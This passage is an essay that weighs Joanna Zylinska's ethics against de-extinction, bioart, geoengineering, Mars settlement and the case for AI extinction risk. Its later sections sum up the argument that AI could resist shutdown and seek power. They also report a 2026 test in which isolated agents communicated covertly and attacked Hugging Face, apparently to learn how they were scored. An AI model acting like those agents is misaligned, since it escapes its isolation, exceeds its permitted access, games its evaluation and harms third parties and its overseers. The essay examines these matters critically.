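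Zylinska's objections from 2014 hold up well here. Her complaint about code resembles an argument biologists made in *Biology Letters* in 2026, which Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, sums up by saying that a species is more than its DNA. Her idea of the cut is also useful because it raises the question of who drew the line around this species and what they gained by it. A company that needs investors gains more by calling the animal a dire wolf than by calling it a grey wolf with a white coat.

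Zylinska can't say which definition of a species is right. The canid specialists can at least say which one serves conservation, because they have already decided that conservation is the aim. Her ethics also doesn't settle whether Colossal should breed more of these wolves. She asks people to respond well to life already formed, and mentions the elephants and band-tailed pigeons "that are still with us", which suggests that living species come before lost ones. But the five wolves are also alive, and their keepers have to decide whether they may breed or ever leave the reserve. Zylinska's ethics makes the keepers responsible for that decision but doesn't help them make it.

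### Art as an "ethics lab"

Zylinska prefers what bioartists do with living matter. In *Crude Matter* (2012), Oron Catts and Ionat Zurr, who founded the SymbioticA laboratory at the University of Western Australia, grew tissue in an installation of local mud, ceramics and glass. They took the idea from the Golem, the creature a rabbi of Prague was said to have made from river clay, and from research showing that the stiffness of the surface under a stem cell affects which kind of tissue the cell becomes. That finding supports Zylinska's case against seeing life as code. For an earlier work, *Victimless Leather*, the pair grew a tiny coat from living cells inside a glass sphere to make visitors think about wearing dead animals.

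Zylinska calls some bioart projects an "ethics lab" because the artists experiment with moral rules as well as with tissue. She admits that many bioartists never reflect on what they make and that good examples are rare.

The technique itself doesn't seem to separate the art from de-extinction. Zylinska also discusses Eduardo Kac's *Edunia*, a petunia that expresses the artist's own DNA in its red veins. Kac moved a sequence from one organism into another, which is what she criticises the pigeon project for proposing. The difference has to lie in what the makers claim and whether they reflect on it. Kac didn't claim to be saving a species. But Colossal has probably made more people argue about what a species is than any gallery has, so if provoking thought is enough, its work also counts as an ethics lab. Zylinska would reply that the makers must do the reflecting themselves and take responsibility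 for the result.

Zylinska also knows several of these artists well, and thanks Catts and Zurr in the book as friends. She judges venture capitalists by their worst motives and artists by their best, though these friendships don't make her wrong about the artists' work. She doesn't draw the sharper contrast that a coat made of cells can't suffer, whereas a wolf or a surrogate dog can.

### Lynas, geoengineering and Mars

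In *The End of Man* (2018), Zylinska extended the criticism to plans for the whole planet. Her main example is Mark Lynas, a British journalist who once destroyed genetically modified crops and later changed his mind about the green movement. In *The God Species* (2011), Lynas argued that environmentalists had made some problems worse, for instance when power companies built coal plants where nuclear ones had been cancelled. He wanted humans to manage the planet consciously, using science, and to stop dreaming of untouched nature.

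Zylinska accepts all of this from Lynas ("So far, so blandly unproblematic"), since she also rejects the idea of untouched nature. She disagrees with him about growth, because he won't ask people to limit it or to question capitalism and the market. She also objects that he writes of "Man" against "Nature", which hides how unequally people bear the consequences. She sees what Lynas and others who share his outlook call a "good Anthropocene", a phrase she takes from Erle Ellis, as a paradise designed by Adam in which "no Eve gets a say".

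This complaint is more about power than about nuclear reactors, and as a criticism of power it has some force. It isn't entirely fair to Lynas, who does accept physical limits. His book follows the "planetary boundaries" that a group of Earth scientists proposed in 2009 for things like carbon dioxide and fresh water, and he claims that economies can keep growing within them. That is an empirical claim, but Zylinska answers it with a joke about Adam rather than with evidence.

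Zylinska mentions geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, only in a list of "capital-driven solutions to climate change", alongside nuclear fission and carbon offsetting. These have little in common. Governments have paid for much of the world's nuclear energy, and an offset is a bookkeeping arrangement. Her questions about power would suit geoengineering much better than the label "capital-driven" does, because a country that sprayed reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth could change the rainfall of countries that had no part in the decision.

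Zylinska says more about Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars. In September 2016 Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, told a congress in Guadalajara that humanity could stay on Earth and eventually die out or become "a multi-planetary species". He wanted to begin in 2022, but SpaceX did not fly to Mars that year. He also wanted to settle a million people there within forty to a hundred years, and warned that the first travellers must be "prepared to die". Zylinska mocks the rockets in the promotional film as "space porn", and places the plan among Silicon Valley schemes that avoid real change on Earth but keep an "escape hatch" open for a "god class".

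Zylinska's point about the shape of a rocket doesn't show whether a second settlement would help humanity survive. Her point about who gets to leave is better. A million settlers would be about one in 8,000 of the people now alive, so the plan could not rescue the population even if it preserved the species.

### Does suspicion delay useful fixes?

Lynas's example of the coal plants suggests a serious objection to Zylinska. If campaigners stop a technology because they distrust it, something worse may replace it, and the people who breathe the smoke are harmed as a result. She accepts the example but doesn't seem to notice that it counts against her.

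Zylinska's defence is in the chapter on politics in *Minimal Ethics*, where she writes that she doesn't want to "suspend any search for solutions or bash science", only to keep the excesses of the debate in check. On this reading, she could support a nuclear plant and still object to anyone who said it made politics unnecessary. But in the same chapter she offers her ethics as a caution against "knowing precisely how to solve the problems" of the Anthropocene. A government that has to choose between coal and nuclear power this year needs a fairly precise idea of how to solve them, and she doesn't consider the harm that waiting could do.

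Colossal Biosciences makes the opposite case in *IUCN SSC Alignment*, its reply to conservationists. It says the aim of the dire wolf project is "not merely symbolic restoration" but new tools for looking after living species as well as lost ones. Colossal has an obvious interest in saying so, but the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which has no such interest, agrees that gene editing might one day remove harmful mutations from small, inbred populations or restore variation they have lost. The group also welcomes money from companies that contribute openly to conservation, even for commercial reasons, because governments and charities don't provide enough.

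Inbreeding is a hard case for Zylinska. Wardens can protect a forest and keep its last few animals alive, but no change in politics or values will restore a gene variant that none of the animals still carries. That part of the problem is technical, so offering a technical remedy for it isn't solutionism. It would be solutionism to say that extinction no longer matters because a laboratory can reverse it. The specialists fear that people will come to believe this and pay less attention to protecting habitats. Neither they nor Zylinska show that this has happened.

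## Does the framework carry over to AI risk, and does it answer the case for it?

Zylinska took several ideas from *Minimal Ethics* into her later writing about artificial intelligence, but they don't answer the argument that AI might kill everyone. That argument depends on what AI systems will do, but most of her criticism is about the stories people tell about AI. She also accepts that the threat may turn out to be real.

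### What the later books take from the 2014 one

AI hardly appears in *Minimal Ethics*. In *The End of Man* (2018), Zylinska describes that later book as a chronological follow-up to *Minimal Ethics*, but also as "a parallel or even an alternative project". The two books share concepts and a short form, but in the later one she traces philosophical ideas in journalism, technology companies' promises, religious belief and politics, rather than working mainly through philosophy.

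In her 2018 book, Zylinska still holds that relations come before the things they relate, and that people must answer for the cuts they make. She again describes a "non-normative" ethics that doesn't tell people what to do, which she now finds in the work of the anthropologist Anna Tsing, and she again offers something small, a "micro-vision". In 2014 she left "better" cuts undefined, but in 2018 she explains that better relations are "fairer and more just" ones. Fairness and justice are values, even though she calls her ethics non-normative, and they give readers something definite to argue about.

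In *AI Art*, Zylinska (2020) cites *Minimal Ethics* in her chapter on AI and the Anthropocene, but only for her earlier criticism of "masculinist solutionism", and alongside *The End of Man*. For Levinas and the limits of traditional moral theory, she refers readers to *Bioethics in the Age of New Media*. The 2014 book therefore only partly underlies her criticism of AI. She took vocabulary and a suspicion of technical fixes from it, but her ethical theory predates it and she developed her argument about AI later.

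Readers have to make some of the connections themselves. Zylinska's chapter on the ethics of AI, for example, doesn't describe training a model as a cut. But a company that decides which answers to reward determines what the model will be like, and under her ethics, the company would be responsible for that.

### Watching a world without people

The 2014 book comes closest to Zylinska's later criticism in a passage on *Life after People*, a series that the History channel broadcast from 2008 to 2010. Each of the twenty episodes is set on an Earth with a population of zero. No war or plague explains why the people have gone. Computer animations show what happens over the next few thousand years, as grass covers the Los Angeles freeways and the John Hancock Center in Chicago falls down. Experts, including the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz, explain the decay.

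Zylinska groups *Life after People* with Emmott's book as "extinction porn" and explains its appeal through Immanuel Kant's account of the sublime. Kant thought a terrifying landscape can give people pleasure and a sense of their own strength, provided they are safe. Viewers of the series, safe at home, watch everything people have built collapse, feel relieved to have survived, and can start again from the same point in the next episode. She concludes that the series celebrates human grandeur and lets viewers avoid asking what they should do.

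Zylinska's claim that collapsing buildings reassure viewers is plausible for a series that never gives a reason for human extinction, because viewers can't prevent something if they don't know its cause. But she has no evidence about actual viewers. In *AI Art* she makes a similar complaint about *The Climate Clock*, an artwork that shows how long the world has until warming reaches certain levels. In June 2019 it showed 14 years until 1.5 degrees and 27 years until 2 degrees. Zylinska thinks such "palatable" figures calm people and make them think they have plenty of time. If both collapsing buildings and plain numbers reassure people, it is hard to see what kind of warning would escape her criticism.

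### Rescue from elsewhere

The "end of man" in the title of the 2018 book means both the extinction of the species and the end of the "White Christian Man" as the main character of history. Zylinska thinks that stories about extinction often keep him as the main character. In the Book of Revelation, the sun turns black and the mountains move, and then a New Jerusalem arrives for the saved. She finds the same sequence in writing about the Anthropocene, where disaster is followed by rescue from "a secularized yet godlike elsewhere". In these stories, people either move to another planet or become something better than human.

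AI appears in the book mainly as a way for humans to become something better. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Homo Deus*, describes investors who regard death as a technical glitch, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human minds to merge with superintelligent machines. Zylinska objects that such accounts treat a human being as a self-sufficient unit that engineers can upgrade. She contrasts these accounts with Hélène Mialet's study of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was famous as a pure mind but worked through a network of nurses, assistants and machines. Mialet argues that other great scientists also depended on such networks, and that the myth of the lone genius hides them.

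Zylinska treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument as another escape story. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their own history, those that survive almost never run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. If one civilisation in a thousand survived to run a million simulated histories, there would be about a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and people who couldn't tell which kind they were in should bet on a simulated one.

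Zylinska says this idea reassures the rich and powerful because it promises that things will change but stay the same for them. She also rejects the assumption that life is a computation that can run in any medium, though Bostrom's assumption was about minds rather than life. She would have a serious objection to his argument if she could show that minds need living bodies, but its appeal to billionaires is not an objection. The argument also doesn't offer much of an escape, since one of its three possibilities is early extinction.

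### The feminist counterapocalypse

Zylinska calls her alternative a "feminist counterapocalypse". She builds on the theologian Catherine Keller, for whom a counter-apocalypse is openly a kind of apocalyptic talk, and imitates the solemn tone of such talk ironically to break the habit. Zylinska also uses Tsing's idea of precarity, or "life without the promise of stability". Tsing studied people who pick matsutake, a mushroom prized in Japan, in the forests of Oregon. Many are immigrants from South East Asia, and others are white Americans who have left or lost standard jobs. Tsing thinks their insecurity is now the general condition. Zylinska also draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that all humans are vulnerable but that political conditions expose some much more than others.

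Zylinska says that accepting precarity doesn't mean resignation. That claim requires her to separate the vulnerability nobody can avoid from particular dangers that people can remove. A mushroom picker will always depend on other people and on the weather, but a government could do something about a picker's lack of health insurance. Zylinska wants fairer relations, so she presumably agrees. By the same distinction, people can accept that they will never fully control their machines and still refuse to build one that might kill them.

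### AI and the "Anthropocene Imperative"

In *The End of Man, One More Time*, an April 2018 post for her publisher's blog, Zylinska directly connects the Anthropocene with prophecies that AI will replace "us". She suggests that Silicon Valley's renewed interest in AI is a response, perhaps an unacknowledged one, to climate change and the threat of extinction. She also gives "AI" a second meaning, the "Anthropocene Imperative", a call to respond to these crises while there is still time. She adds that a counterapocalypse would contest technical rescue schemes without opposing technology itself.

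In *AI Art*, Zylinska goes further, saying that AI research looks like a "displacement activity", something people do to avoid facing climate change. She cites the physicist Max Tegmark's account of the 2014 meeting that founded the Future of Life Institute. Those present agreed that their first major goal should be to bring AI safety into mainstream research, though they also thought biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention. Tegmark's reason was that climate change might cause havoc in fifty to two hundred years, while many experts expected AI to have a greater impact within decades. Zylinska replies that climate change is already affecting life on Earth, while the threat from AI was "mainly speculation at this point", partly because nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most kinds of thinking.

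The reply answers Tegmark's dates well, but it doesn't explain why people work on AI. Zylinska's book contains a simpler explanation. She credits a huge increase in computing power, and in a note she quotes the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen on a 2012 contest in which a neural network from Toronto easily beat its rivals at labelling images. Investors who saw machines improve that quickly had a reason to put money into them, whether or not they worried about rising sea levels.

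Zylinska doesn't rule out that intelligent machines could one day threaten the species, even if there is nothing to worry about now. She quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that working to stop AI from turning evil was like working on overpopulation on Mars, but she takes this only as advice to speak with more restraint. She wants artists to tell better stories about AI and governments to regulate it. She trusts regulation more than corporate "AI ethics", which she says is often a smokescreen.

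### The case for the danger

A prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true. The Bible describes a great flood, but flooding is also a real danger in the Netherlands, which needs dykes to prevent it. The interests of the people who make a prediction don't settle whether it is true either. A locksmith who says that a back door is easy to force may want to sell a lock, but the owner can check by trying the door.

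Zylinska herself quotes a reason for fearing AI that has nothing to do with the Book of Revelation. I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. In 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Zylinska presents this as the horror of a man who had lost his optimism and doesn't discuss his point about competition.

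Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a fuller case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI does well at its tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. It may therefore end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Whatever it pursued, it would be more likely to succeed if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A system far more capable than people would then have a reason to push them aside, even if it wasn't hostile to them. Critics can dispute these steps, for example by doubting that training produces stable goals or that intelligence alone gives so much power, but criticising the way people tell the story doesn't address them.

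Some of the behaviour that worries Yudkowsky and Soares has now happened. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. This is a long way from extinction, but Zylinska had no such case to consider when she called the threat speculative in 2020.

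Two of her other remarks in *AI Art* make the danger look greater. Tegmark hopes engineers will give advanced AI goals that match human ones, but she answers that humans have never agreed on goals, even about the value of life. She also suggests that a machine's intelligence might take a form people don't recognise, as they failed to recognise it in the octopus. If she is right about both, such a machine will be harder to control.

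### Who "we" are

Zylinska objects that people who talk about humanity designing itself into extinction treat a "strangely unified 'we'" as both culprit and victim. The objection is fair even if the danger is real. If AI killed everyone, a mushroom picker in Oregon would die along with the engineers, but only the engineers and their employers would have built it, so it would be misleading to say that "we" caused the extinction.

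She also gives readers a reason to look at who decides which dangers come first. She notes that the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board included Bostrom and Elon Musk, and people who build or fund technology may prefer remedies they can build. But some people who fear extinction want a political remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop all development of superintelligence, which is much stricter than anything Zylinska proposes.

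Her emphasis on relations also helps us think about the Hugging Face attack, although she wasn't writing about anything like it. In the films and television series she discusses, a robot turns on its maker. In this case, a company set a test, and the agents attacked a different company, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anyone who looked only for a wicked machine would miss the people who designed the test and the barriers around it.

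### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Critics of talk about AI and extinction often say it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as reproducing bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

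Zylinska's claim differs slightly from the one Hoes and Gilardi tested. Her "displacement activity" is about researchers and investors who neglect the climate, not about newspaper readers who forget about biased software. She comes closer at the end of *AI Art*, where she says that people should worry more about AI's present than its futures, because companies now turn everyone's behaviour into data. But someone can agree with that without thinking that AI's futures distract people from its present.

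The experiments therefore don't refute her, because people's answers after reading a headline can't show how a foundation spends its money or which problems a young scientist chooses to work on. To support her claim about researchers, she would need evidence about such decisions, and one meeting in 2014 provides little of it.

### How much does human survival matter?

Many people who worry about AI also disagree with Zylinska about what would be lost if humans died out. In *Minimal Ethics*, she calls extinction "part and parcel of the process" of evolution. Microbes were here before people and will no doubt outlast them, and she finds it "hubristically naive" for humans to try to escape the fate of other species by adapting better. She suggests that people work out how to die better, and even how to become extinct better. Read literally, her injunction to protect life's unfolding would allow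 a disaster that killed every human and spared the microbes.

Zylinska doesn't write as if she would accept that. In *AI Art*, she complains that AI researchers are turning away from problems that concern "our survival", and she ends by arguing that the shared human future isn't lost yet. Her ethics also contains a reason to want humans to survive, though she doesn't develop it. If, as she believes, only humans can reflect on what they do and answer for it, ethics on Earth would end if humans died out.

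Bostrom gives human survival far more weight than Zylinska does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he considers an Earth that supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lived for a century, there would be ten thousand trillion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives on average. Hardly any other cause could do as much good.

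Zylinska distrusts calculations made from no particular standpoint, and some philosophers reject counting the future people who would never exist if humanity died out, because people who never exist can't lose anything. But nobody needs that count to oppose an extinction that could happen soon, which would kill about eight billion people alive now. This reason holds even though every species eventually dies out, just as doctors have reason to treat patients who will all eventually die.

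The disagreement matters more when a disaster would leave some people alive. Bostrom wouldn't count it as an existential catastrophe if most of humanity died but the survivors could rebuild and flourish. He would still think it terrible, but by his arithmetic it would be far less bad than extinction. Zylinska starts from the people most exposed, and she is suspicious of any rescue that saves the species by saving a few.
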